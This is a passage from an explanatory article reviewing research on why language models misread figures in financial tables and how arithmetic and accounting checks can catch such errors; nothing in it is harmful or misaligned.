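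Without code, the three models reached only 29% to 68% even on repaired tables. They are also cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6, which repaired most of the damage in the Microsoft test, so the gap between marking and repairing is probably smaller for the strongest models.

### Reading from a picture of the page

Scanners were changing figures in documents before anyone used language models to read them. In 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox scanners were replacing digits. In his scan of a building plan, three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres. To save space, the machines stored a picture of a symbol once and reused it wherever a similar one appeared, so a 6 could become an 8. The wrong digits were as sharp as the rest of the page, so they didn't look like scanning errors. Xerox released a software fix.

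Models that turn page images into text make similar-looking errors. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of text recognition on financial pages, includes an output with 21,829,000 where the page has 21,429,000. These models can also drop labels. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a converter working on a clean page dropped the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a set of environmental, social and governance scores. The next model in line therefore receives three scores but only two labels.

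In *AI can't read an investor deck*, Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they read images instead of text. Working for Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with data made by experts, they wrote 25 tasks from earnings reports, investor presentations and similar documents. Each task required a calculation with a single correct number. The models received either an image of the page or the same information as text.

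| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 56% |

There were 25 tasks, so these gaps amount to four or five answers per model. The pages also contained many charts, which are harder to read than printed numbers. One task asked for the distance between two trend lines on a price chart. All three models gave the correct $4.00 from text, but Claude answered $2.00 and GPT-5.4 answered $4.30 from the image. Writing the page out as text may also have made the relevant numbers easier to find, in which case the comparison overstates how many errors came from misreading the image.

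Images of simple tables hurt performance much less. Tian and colleagues drew their tables as plain pictures and gave them to six small models that accept images. Four scored 1 to 3 points higher with text, and the other two scored higher with the pictures.

In the Microsoft test without code, damaging the tables lowered Claude's accuracy by 23 points when it read them as pictures and by 16 when it read them as text. GPT-5.4 lost less with pictures (12 points) than with text (21), but it had started from a much lower score on pictures.

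### Why similarity scores miss a lost minus sign

Developers usually judge a table converter by how closely its output resembles a correct version. The most common measure for tables is TEDS, which treats a table as a tree, with the table at the top, its rows below and the cells below those. *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026) gives the formula:

TEDS = 1 − d ÷ n

Here d is the total weight of the edits that would turn one tree into the other, and n is the number of elements in the larger tree. Adding or removing an element has a weight of 1, and changing the text in a cell has a weight equal to the share of its characters that have to change.

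Take a table with 40 rows and 5 columns. It has 200 cells, 40 rows and the table itself, or 241 elements. If a converter turns (40) into 40, it loses two of four characters, which costs 0.5:

TEDS = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 241 ≈ 0.998

Swapping the headings FY2025 and FY2024 lowers the score even less, to about 0.999, because the headings differ by only one character in six. Every figure in the two columns is then assigned to the wrong year. An extra blank row misleads nobody, but it adds six elements and lowers the score to about 0.976. The TEDS penalty for the blank row is therefore almost twelve times the penalty for the loss that became a profit.

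*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the same objection to character error rates for ordinary text.

*Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) compared converters on 451 tables. Excluding converters that often missed tables entirely, TEDS scores were between 0.66 and 0.88, although the converters visibly differed in quality. Google's Gemini 3 models did best when another language model graded the output, but a manual check still found values that were altered or attached to the wrong headings. Horn and Keuper add that for some uses a missing table may be better than a corrupted one.

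One alternative is to score each value together with its heading. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) treats every row as a record and counts how many of its entries match under the same heading. If a converter swapped the two years in the invented statement, only the row labels would still match, and the score would fall to 0.33. This measure catches swapped headings very well but barely penalizes a single lost sign, which is one wrong entry among about 200 and leaves the score near 0.995. The published table score averages this measure with an older similarity score, which reduces the penalty further.

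Doulcet and colleagues, from the same company, therefore made their newer measure depend on the kind of error. A critical error should lower the score by at least ten points out of 100, regardless of table size, and a harmless difference in format should not lower it at all. They checked several measures by inserting known errors into correct outputs. On a scale where 100 means that a measure follows these rules perfectly, the new table score reached 87.8, the best measure from outside the company reached 58.2, and their own earlier measure, which penalized 80% of the harmless changes, scored −9.7. They tuned the new measure on these same tests, so its lead is unsurprising, but the older measures do break these rules.

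A language model judge did not solve the problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 usually chose a correct output over a faulty one, but when both had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time.

On the new measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 for tables and Gemini 4 Argon scored 92.8, close to the 94.6 of the company's own best converter. Even an average of 94.1 could mean a ten-point critical error on more than half of the pages, or a complete failure on one page in seventeen.

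## Why the wrong answer sounds right

A lost minus sign or a shifted column explains why a figure is wrong, but not why the answer around it reads so well. One explanation has four parts:

- The sentence around a figure is equally fluent whether the figure is right or wrong.
- Finding the cell is a separate step, which can fail while everything else works.
- The text that follows builds on the wrong figure.
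- Training rewards a direct answer more than a stated doubt.

The evidence is good on fluency and cell-finding, thinner on how errors build up, and mostly indirect on training.

### The same sentence fits both figures

"The company made an operating profit of $40,000" is as grammatical as the same sentence with "loss". A model writes either one token by token, and the sign of the figure in the table matters for only one or two of those tokens. Suppose the model gives "profit" a probability of 60% and "loss" 40%, and then picks "profit". The user can't tell from the sentence that "loss" was almost as likely.

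Even a program that records the probabilities can miss the uncertainty. Suppose the sentence has twelve tokens and the model gave each of the other eleven a probability of 99%. The probability of the whole sentence is 0.99¹¹ × 0.6, or about 54%. This probability falls as sentences get longer, so developers often use an average per token instead. Here that average is the twelfth root of 0.54, or about 95%, which looks nearly certain.

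*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in finished prose. Four AI agents, including ones running GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies, and an automatic checker compared 77,272 claims from the memos with the companies' official documents. Less than 2% of each agent's claims contradicted the documents, but 37% to 41% of its memos contained at least one such claim. Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 188 of the 200 contradictions they examined. The errors included growth figures with the wrong sign and values swapped between neighbouring rows of a table of company forecasts.

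Luo and colleagues argue, without testing it experimentally, that nobody can tell which claim is wrong just by reading the memo. The medal table used by Yang and colleagues gives a small demonstration. The Soviet Union's gold medals appeared as "\*7\*", and the model that misread them as silver medals added that it was "assuming the \*7\* is 7". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checking the answer without the solution, approved it and praised the model for being open about its assumption. The answer expressed doubt only about the asterisks, not about the column.

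Small models can report a fall as a rise in the same tone they use for correct answers. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a test of financial calculations, Mistral-7B gave a number for every problem but got only 29% right. It reported a 9.44% decline as a 6.83% increase, and a 30.42% decline as a 31.48% increase. Mistral-7B is far weaker than current models, but a stronger model that made the same mistake could phrase it at least as well.

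### How a model finds a cell

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that sets how much it contributes to the processing of the current one. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record these weights and see which cells of a table get the most weight.

*How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a lookup into three stages. The model connects the question with the table's contents, works out the cell's position, and extracts its contents. The researchers found these stages mainly with activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and watching whether the answer changes. The model finds the position by counting, so if it miscounts by one column, the extraction stage can still work correctly and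 return the figure from a neighbouring column.

Models may also use this kind of addressing outside tables. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studied short prose passages about people or countries and their attributes. It found that the models represented each attribute as a position on something like a grid, with one index for the entity and another for the type of fact. That fits the row and column patterns that *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* found for Markdown tables.

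Wang, Qin and colleagues recorded attention in 16 open models for *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026). The early layers spread attention over the whole table, the middle layers concentrated it on a few cells, and the later layers strengthened those cells' contribution to the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked which nation had won the most gold medals, its middle layers focused on the "China" cell and the "Gold" heading.

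They then blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. For TAMA, a table model based on Llama, blocking the last quarter lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points, so the model had already taken in most of the relevant table content by then. Qwen models did badly whichever quarter the researchers blocked. Finding the right cell therefore looks like a distinct step in the Llama family but more spread out across the layers in Qwen.

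In 200 lookups, the researchers also checked whether the right cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in the middle layers, a generous cutoff for a small table. It was missing in 52.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 74.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When it was among the 20, Llama answered correctly only 66% of the time and Qwen only 71%. Low attention to the right cell often accompanies a wrong answer, but it doesn't account for all the errors.

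Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Table to Cell*, found a weaker match between attention and the relevant cells. They used 1,600 tables in which people had verified the cells relevant to a question. They measured the match with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen relevant cell gets more attention than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B scored 0.62, and its score varied considerably with row order. Kwok and colleagues treat attention as a proxy, not a full account of what causes an answer. That seems right, since small models answer many table questions correctly despite such diffuse attention.

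Near misses are common in a related task, table reconstruction. *Rethinking the Pointer Loss in Table Structure Recognition* (2026) examined software that links pieces of text to table cells. When the software chose the wrong cell, that cell was directly beside, above or below the right one 59.2% of the time. The right cell received about 6% of the attention in these cases, while cells one or two steps away together received 48%. This software doesn't answer questions, so the percentages don't apply to models that do, but in a financial statement the cell one step away usually holds last year's figure or the figure for the next line.

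This evidence is all correlational, apart from the patching and blocking tests. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues intervened more directly by increasing a model's attention to the entire table when it was about to cite a value, and the model made fewer errors afterwards. They mention this among the limitations of their work and give no numbers, so it is only a promising lead. It would also be useful to know whether extra attention to the right cell helps more than extra attention to the whole table.

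### Building on the first figure

Each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Once a model has written that the invented company made an operating profit of $40,000, the natural continuation is that profit doubled from $20,000, helped by a 20% rise in revenue. The revenue figure is correct and $40,000 is double $20,000, so a reader who checks whether the paragraph makes sense will find that it does.

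When Qwen3-8B miscounted the cycling table, it skipped one of 20 rows, wrote that it might have miscounted, and listed the rows again. It then renumbered them from 0 instead of 1 and listed them twice more, omitting the same row every time. Yang and colleagues report that models often repeat a first error in this way, relying more on their own text than on the table, but they give only this example and no rate.

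*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites earlier research with a matching explanation. That research, which wasn't specific to tables, traced false statements about an input to models attending to the text they had already generated instead of the source.

The investment memos offer some indirect evidence. In a memo about Home Depot, the agent running GPT-5.5 wrote in three separate sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. This agent made about 63 claims per memo and got 1.77% of them wrong. If the errors were independent, 68% of its memos would have contained at least one, but only 37% did, so the errors clustered heavily in certain memos. For the other three agents, the same calculation gives 43% to 47%, and the actual shares were 40% to 41%, so their errors clustered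 only a little.

The errors may cluster because the agent repeated mistakes from its earlier sections. Of its 402 errors, 132 were false statements that something was undisclosed, which are easy to repeat. But some companies' documents may also be harder to read. The agent could also have failed to find the Home Depot figure three times, for the same reason each time, without relying on its earlier sections.

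Models don't always reinforce their own errors. In Nandula's test on company filings, longer reasoning roughly halved the number of wrong answers that passed the checks. Yang and colleagues found that regenerating a faulty passage can remove the error. The new attempt starts without the wrong figure in its context, which fits the idea that the model's own text contributed to the error, though a second try would fix some random slips anyway.

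### A remembered or expected figure

A model may also have a figure in memory that conflicts with the one in the table. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested this with a football database. They made a copy and replaced facts that models probably know, such as a club's country or a player's birthplace, with different but valid values. They asked 214 matched questions about both versions, and the correct answer was always the one given by the supplied tables.

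| Accuracy with real / changed facts | One table | Linked tables | Several steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98% / 100% | 95% / 89% | 95% / 89% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% / 100% | 95% / 85% | 77% / 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% / 69% | 78% / 35% | 41% / 31% |

The two newer models followed the table on simple lookups even when it contradicted well-known facts. They did so less reliably when a question required them to connect several tables or compare records over time. Wang and Liu read the explanations that came with changed answers and found that many cited real-world knowledge instead of the supplied values.

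They have not yet tested what the models answer without any table, or counted how many wrong answers match the original facts, so some of the gap may have other causes. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the 19-point gap on the hardest questions is 14 of 74 questions.

Memory can also help a model answer correctly, which makes its reading look better than it is. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names and figures in documents with fictitious ones, and models answered questions about the documents less accurately, even when the answers had stayed the same. So a test that uses the published accounts of famous companies may overstate how well a model would read the accounts of a small private one.

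For company accounts, the risk of a conflict probably depends on how well known the company is. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models more than 197,000 questions about the finances of listed US companies. The models gave more correct answers about large companies and recent years, but also more invented figures. *Task Matters* (2025) describes earlier research in which models more often repeated a wrong memorized answer if it also appeared in the supplied text.

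An annual report creates this risk. A model trained before the FY2025 results came out may remember the FY2024 profit, which the FY2025 report prints again in the next column. The research wasn't about accounts, so we don't know how often this makes a model swap the columns.

A model with no memory of a company might still be biased toward reporting a profit. In *FinVeriQA*, Ministral 3 8B, a newer model than Mistral-7B, answered 72% of the problems correctly. Every time it got a change wrong, it dropped the minus sign, for example by writing 11.30 instead of −11.30. A bias toward positive numbers could explain these errors, but so could a tendency to give the size of a change without its direction.

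### Rewards for answering

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I'm not sure", a model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 points if it answers and none if it declines. Even with a 5% chance of being right, it scores higher on average by answering. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a model with probability p of being right averages p − (1 − p) points by answering, so it should answer only when p is above 50%. Developers who train or select models with the first scoring method therefore favour those that always answer. *FinHopper* uses this method.

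A different reward can encourage models to express doubt honestly. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models to state their confidence as a percentage and penalizes them with a version of the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a model is right two-thirds of the time, always stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.33 per answer. Always stating 67% gives 0.22, the lowest average for any fixed percentage.

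The arithmetic behind the incentive argument is sound, but the table studies don't test the argument. Both Yang et al. and Wang et al. examined finished models, so their results can't show what a different reward would have done. The closest evidence comes from Table-R1-Zero-7B, whose extra training rewarded right answers to table questions but didn't teach it to cite cells more carefully. That result doesn't show whether the model also became less willing to admit doubt.

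More doubt would not help much if the model doubted everything, because users would soon learn to ignore it. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) gave models a checklist and asked whether sets of financial statements were consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as faulty.

### What models say about their own confidence

Asking a model how sure it is seems an obvious remedy. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) asked five models 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables and had them give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. AUROC in this table is the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one.

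| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.81 |

All five models were overconfident, by 23 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o was the most accurate and gave the highest confidence scores, but its scores were almost useless for finding its errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, tended to give lower scores when it was wrong.

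A developer can correct a model's average confidence without helping users tell which answers are wrong. If a model claims 98% confidence in every answer and is right 69% of the time, replacing each 98% with 69% makes it well calibrated overall, but every answer still has the same score. On Llama-3.3-70B, standard corrections cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 32 percentage points to under 5, while AUROC stayed at 0.52. When Voss added features such as the size of the table and the complexity of the question, AUROC rose to 0.62.

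Asking a model afterwards whether its answer was correct didn't work reliably either. On a harder set of table questions, this method scored 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which means the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Checking whether repeated answers agreed worked better, scoring 0.78 to 0.86. All five models tested are now old, and one researcher's comparison isn't enough to establish how the latest ones behave.

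*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating different signs of confidence as interchangeable. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence percentages it writes are not, or the reverse, and users see only the text. Voss didn't include answer-token probabilities in the comparison, so it is unknown whether they would have exposed GPT-4o's errors. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that even a direct comparison can mislead, because the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better for the same answers.

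### Signals inside the model

An error that the wording hides may still be detectable from the model's internal activity. Researchers test this by training a small program, called a probe, on the internal activity behind answers already marked right or wrong. If the probe then recognises new errors, the activity contained information that the text did not.

Probes work fairly well on general questions. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) predicted errors before the model had written anything. Its main probe reached an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the model and the questions. Question length alone gave 0.50 to 0.60, so the probe was detecting more than length.

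*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared probes with sampling methods, which draw several answers from a model. In all twelve combinations of model and question set, the best probe outscored the sampling methods by at least 0.37, and no sampling method scored above 0.55. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 to 0.86 that Voss obtained from repeated answers about tables. The results possibly differ because the probe study included TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. A model may repeat a misconception every time, whereas an error in reading a table often changes from one attempt to the next.

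A detector with a high AUROC still raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the detector has an AUROC of 0.85. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the right answers catches about 57% of the wrong ones. The user gets 95 false alarms and 29 real errors, so about one warning in four is correct. An auditor might find that worthwhile, but someone asking a quick question might not.

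Nobody seems to have published a probe of this kind for table questions. The closest is the checker Kwok and colleagues made for their own system. One model first writes a plan that names the column for each step, and the checker measures how much of the answering model's attention to the table falls on the planned cells. This could expose a step where the model looks at the neighbouring year instead of the planned one. But if the plan names the wrong year, the attention will match it and the step will pass. The complete system was about 16 points more accurate than the best comparable open system, but it also added planning and tools, so the gain doesn't measure the checker alone.

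Internal signals also can't reveal that a converter lost a sign before the model received the table, because the error happened outside the model. Users of most commercial models can't inspect internal activity, so the developer would have to turn the signal into a visible warning.

### An experiment to separate the causes

If the input was intact, four possible explanations remain: loss of the table's layout, weak attention to the right cell, bias toward a remembered or typical value, and training incentives. More than one may apply to the same error, because training incentives could explain why a model gives no warning but not why it read the wrong cell.

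Layout has the strongest causal evidence. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reordered rows and columns while keeping the header row on top, which leaves the information unchanged. Random shuffling sometimes made answers worse. A table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion such arrangements, so they also wrote a program to search for the most damaging ones, which significantly lowered the performance of a wide range of models. Memory can't easily explain this drop, because the facts stayed the same, but weak attention can, since it may be how a confusing layout causes errors.

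An experiment on financial statements could separate the causes by changing a few cells, much as Wang and Liu did with football. Suppose a well-known company really made operating profits of 52 in FY2025 and 35 in FY2024. The researchers change these to a loss of 40 and a profit of 20, adjust the costs so that everything still adds up, and ask the model for the FY2025 result. An answer of 52 or 35 comes from memory, a profit of 20 comes from the wrong column, and a profit of 40 means the model lost the sign.

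Further versions of the same statement would test each explanation separately:

| Possible cause | What the researchers change | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Lost layout | Write the year and row label beside every figure | Fewer answers of 20 |
| Weak attention | Increase attention to the right cell in an open model | Fewer wrong cells from identical text |
| Memory | Give the company an invented name | Answers of 52 and 35 disappear |
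| Typical value | Make the FY2025 result a profit of 40 | Far fewer sign errors than with the loss |
| Training incentives | Train one copy of the model with a penalty for confident errors | As many misreadings, but more warnings |

The income statement would have to be long, or the question would have to require several steps. GPT-5.4-Mini made no mistakes on the 61 simplest questions about changed football facts, so a short statement would probably produce too few errors to compare.

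## Accounting identities and other arithmetic checks

When a loss has been misread as a profit, the other figures in the statement often reveal the error, even though the wording of the answer may not. In the invented company's FY2025, expenses exceed gross profit, so an operating profit of 40 can't be right. This check uses an accounting identity, an equation that the figures in a set of accounts must satisfy. A program can check such equations almost instantly, and simple algebra shows in advance which misreadings they will expose.

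### Two subtotal rules

With costs written as negative numbers, the income statement has two subtotal rules for each year:

revenue + cost of sales − gross profit = 0

gross profit + selling expenses + administrative expenses − operating result = 0

The FY2025 figures, in thousands of dollars, give 1,200 − 900 − 300 = 0 and 300 − 150 − 190 + 40 = 0.

The general form works for any number of rules. Let x be the list of the year's six figures, and let A be the grid of numbers by which the rules multiply them:

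```
         Revenue  Cost  Gross  Selling  Admin  Operating
Rule 1      1       1    -1       0       0        0
Rule 2      0       0     1       1       1       -1
```

Multiplying each figure by the number in its column and adding along a row gives that rule's result. The two results together are Ax, and a correct statement satisfies Ax = 0. If a model misreads some figures, it has x + e instead of x, where e lists the errors. The program then calculates:

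A(x + e) = Ax + Ae = Ae

The rules can't catch errors when Ae is zero, however large they are, because the misread statement still adds up.

| Misreading | Gap in rule 1 | Gap in rule 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| FY2025 operating result read as 40 | 0 | −80 |
| FY2025 gross profit read as −300 | 600 | −600 |
| The two years' operating results exchanged | 0 | −60 in FY2025, 60 in FY2024 |
| FY2025 column placed one row too low | 2,100 | −560 |
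| Both whole columns exchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Every amount a thousand times too large | 0 | 0 |
| Selling and administrative expenses exchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Every sign reversed | 0 | 0 |

Flipping a figure's sign leaves a gap of twice that figure in every rule that contains it, so flipping the operating result leaves a gap of 80. Swapping the two years' values in one row leaves a gap equal to the difference between them, here 60. The column that slipped down a row breaks both rules by a wide margin, although Claude Opus 4.6 had the most trouble with this kind of damage in the Microsoft test.

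The last four misreadings pass arithmetic checks because each one replaces a consistent set of figures with another consistent set. Swapping the columns puts each under the wrong year, but each still adds up. Multiplying everything by a thousand gives $1.2 billion − $900 million = $300 million, which is also correct. Swapping selling and administrative expenses leaves their total at 340. Reversing every sign also keeps the sums consistent, and the result matches the convention in some accounting exports, where 40 means a loss.

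These checks need a full column of figures, but an answer may contain only one. A program can insert the model's figure into the statement and run the rules again, but it needs a reliable copy of the other five figures. With that copy, it could also compare the answer directly with the right cell. The subtotal rules are therefore most useful when the copy may be wrong, for example after a conversion from PDF.

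### How much rounding to allow

Correct statements sometimes break the rules slightly, because companies round each figure separately. Suppose revenue was $1,200,400 and cost of sales was $899,600, which leaves a gross profit of $300,800. In thousands, the statement shows 1,200, (900) and 301, so the first rule is off by 1.

Rounding to the nearest unit changes a figure by at most half a unit. In a rule with k figures, the rounding differences can therefore add up to at most:

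k ÷ 2 units

The limit is 1.5 for the first rule, which has three figures, and 2 for the second, which has four. The printed figures are whole numbers, so rounding alone can leave a gap of at most 1 in the first rule and 2 in the second.

XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022), a specification for checking totals in computer-readable accounts, allows for rounding. It gives each rounded figure a range of half a unit on either side, adds up the ranges of the parts, and accepts the total if its range overlaps or touches the summed range. According to XBRL International, the previous version ignored rounding and raised false warnings. The new version also has a setting for companies that cut off digits instead of rounding, because cutting 3.7 to 3 changes the figure by more than half a unit.

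Allowing for rounding lets some small sign flips through. A flipped sign leaves a gap of twice the figure's size, so the error can pass the check if the figure is no larger than k ÷ 4. Under the second rule, a loss of $1,000 could pass as a profit of $1,000, and even a reversal that small may be material.

Long sums need a wider limit. For 30 items and a total, the limit is 15.5 units, so a 7 with the wrong sign could pass. But the gap reaches that limit only if all the rounding differences push it in the same direction. If they are independent and evenly spread, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.6 units and will rarely exceed 5. A program could use a limit of 5 if its users accept an occasional false alarm.

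### Finding which sign is wrong

The size of a gap can also help locate the error. Reversing a number's sign changes the total by twice that number, so a gap of 80 could come from a 40 with the wrong sign, and the misread FY2025 column contains only one 40. Scholtus (2011), in *Algorithms for Correcting Sign Errors and Rounding Errors in Business Survey Data*, developed a systematic version of this idea at Statistics Netherlands. Businesses that report their profits and losses to the agency on survey forms sometimes leave out a minus sign or swap a revenue with its matching cost.

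The method keeps the reported amounts and treats their signs as unknown. It looks for the fewest sign changes and exchanges that make every rule hold, allowing up to 2 units for rounding. For the misread income statement, changing 40 to −40 is enough. Reversing the other five figures would also satisfy both rules, but that takes five changes.

Scholtus tried the method on 17,258 profit-and-loss accounts for 2007, of which 1,793 broke at least one rule. The method repaired 392 of these, or 22%. Most of the repairs swapped a revenue and a cost rather than changing a sign. Many businesses had used an electronic form that warned them about inconsistent amounts, so they had probably corrected other errors before submitting it.

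People made these errors, so the percentages don't apply to language models, but the method does. It assumes that wrong signs caused any error that changing signs can repair. This is sometimes false, so a checker for a model's answer should flag the suspect cell for rereading instead of correcting it automatically.

### A rule-based checker on company filings

FINVERBENCH measures how many errors a fixed set of rules finds. Panda took the income statements, balance sheets and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies in the S&P 500 from the XBRL data in their annual filings. A balance sheet lists a company's assets (what it owns), liabilities (what it owes) and equity (the difference, which belongs to its owners).

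Panda made 1,985 sets of statements from this data. Of these, 43 were clean and 1,942 had exactly one altered figure. Each change raised or lowered the figure by 0.5% to 20%, except in one small group, where it was 25%. The program checked 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

| Type of error | Example | Errors | Found |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sums within a statement | Altered inventory no longer fits total current assets | 516 | 31.0% |
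| Links across statements | Net income differs between the income and cash flow statements | 738 | 100% |
| Year over year | An altered prior-year balance no longer matches this year's opening balance | 516 | 14.2% |
| Size of change | Any visible figure altered by 0.5%, 2%, 10% or 25% | 172 | 32.0% |
| **All** | | **1,942** | **52.8%** |

The program raised no false alarms, but this was guaranteed because the clean statements satisfied all 15 rules from the start. Panda had left out companies with inconsistent source data and calculated some missing figures so that they fitted exactly. Statements taken directly from a PDF would fit the rules less neatly.

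The perfect result across statements is also due in large part to the test design. Two of the three kinds of error in that group altered net income on the income statement, and the third altered closing cash on the cash flow statement. Both figures also appear in another statement, so two simple comparisons are enough to catch all 738 errors.

At the strictest setting, the program found changes below 1% about as often as changes above 20%. The algebra predicts this, because a change of any size leaves a gap if the figure appears in a rule, and no gap otherwise. A tolerance based on rounding is much safer than a percentage. When the program ignored discrepancies of up to 5%, it found only 21.5% of the errors, and with a margin of 20% it found 3.7%.

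These results don't directly measure how well the rules catch silent inversions, because none of the changes was as large as a sign flip, which changes a figure by 200% of its size. A flip in a figure that the rules cover should be at least as easy to catch as the errors Panda tested. This doesn't extend to column swaps, because Panda altered only one figure at a time.

Even when the program detected an error, it identified the right figure only 62.6% of the time. If net income is 50 in one statement and 51 in another, the comparison shows a discrepancy but not which figure is wrong.

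Panda then extended the program to 30 rules. The larger set found every error but also flagged every clean statement, so its warnings were worthless. One added rule required capital expenditure, the money spent on things like buildings and equipment, to equal all the cash used for investing. Companies also buy other businesses and sell investments, but the extracted data left those items out. Such rules could be off by more than 1,000% on correct statements. XBRL International warns that its own checks can raise false alarms for the same reason, when a report contains enough figures to start a calculation but not to complete it.

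A user's own table usually has all its rows, so a program could avoid this problem by taking the rules from the table. It would have to recognise the subtotals, which is harder in plain text without the bold type. But in a workbook, the formula in the gross profit cell often contains the rule, and a program can read it before the conversion.

### Comparing years and filings

A rule that links one year to the next can catch an exchange of whole columns. Suppose the invented company's cash flow statement ends with these rows:

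| In thousands of dollars | FY2025 | FY2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash at start of year | 50 | 35 |
| Change in cash | (20) | 15 |
| Cash at end of year | 30 | 50 |

Each column adds up, and would still add up if a model swapped the two columns. But cash at the start of FY2025 must equal cash at the end of FY2024, and in the table both are 50. After a swap, "FY2025" would start with 35 and "FY2024" would end with 30, so the check would fail. The *Calculations 1.1* standard doesn't include checks across periods, so a developer would have to add this one.

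The income statement has no such link, so detecting a swap there requires a second document. The company's accounts for FY2024 reported an operating profit of 20. If a model reads the FY2025 report and gives the FY2024 result as −40, comparing it with the earlier accounts exposes the swap. The same comparison would catch a wrong unit or exchanged expense rows in the FY2024 column. It can't directly confirm the FY2025 figures, which are new, but a misread unit or column usually affects both years.

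Companies sometimes restate earlier figures to correct an error or to group items differently, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model misread the table. Nobody seems to have measured how many silent inversions this comparison would catch. Panda's checker found so few year-over-year errors perhaps partly because it had only one filing per company, and an altered prior-year balance often can't be checked against anything else in the same filing.

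For companies that file XBRL data, a program can compare the model's answer with the tagged value, which comes with the exact period, the currency and the full amount. One comparison can expose a wrong sign, year, unit or row, including all four of the misreadings that passed the subtotal rules. The program must match the row in the statement to the right tag. It must also allow for XBRL recording costs as positive numbers, or it would mark −190 as an error when that is the correct reading of (190).

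XBRL data also contains errors, including scaling errors and the wrong signs that SEC staff described in 2011. XBRL US (2025) passed on a notice that SEC staff had found scaling errors in the market value of shares held by outside investors in annual reports for fiscal 2024. An old analysis by the data company Calcbench, summarised in *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*, found wrong signs in about half of all filings and scale errors in 8% to 12%.

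Those percentages are for filings with at least one error, and a filing contains many figures, so any one figure was much less likely to be wrong. Automatic checks have also improved the data since then. XBRL US's *SEC Filers Decreased Errors by 64 Percent* (2016) reports that drop between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, for errors covered by XBRL US's first set of rules. When a model's answer and the XBRL value disagree, the model is more likely to be wrong for most figures, but someone still has to check the page.

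Most private companies' accounts and internal budgets have no XBRL data. For these, a checker has to rely on earlier versions of the same document and on general knowledge of what the figures should look like.

### Expected signs, units and plausible ranges

It makes sense to use both the subtotal rules and a list of expected signs. If every sign is reversed, the subtotal rules still hold, but the list catches the error because revenue should almost never be negative. The list misses a single flipped operating result, which the subtotal rules catch.

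Statistics Netherlands prints a minus sign beside certain costs on its forms. Some respondents write a second one, which turns the cost into a negative number. Scholtus explains that the office automatically removes the extra sign. This is safe because the form fixes the meaning of each box. An arbitrary spreadsheet has no such fixed meanings, so the same correction could remove the minus sign from a genuine refund or reversal.

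Accounting identities still hold when a whole statement uses the wrong unit, because the error multiplies both sides by the same factor. Finding the error requires comparison with a number it didn't affect. When Dutch businesses report in euros instead of thousands of euros, Statistics Netherlands finds the error by comparing their revenue with the tax register. If a business isn't in the register, the office divides its revenue by its number of employees and compares the result with the previous year's median. If the difference is large enough, the office divides all the reported amounts by 1,000.

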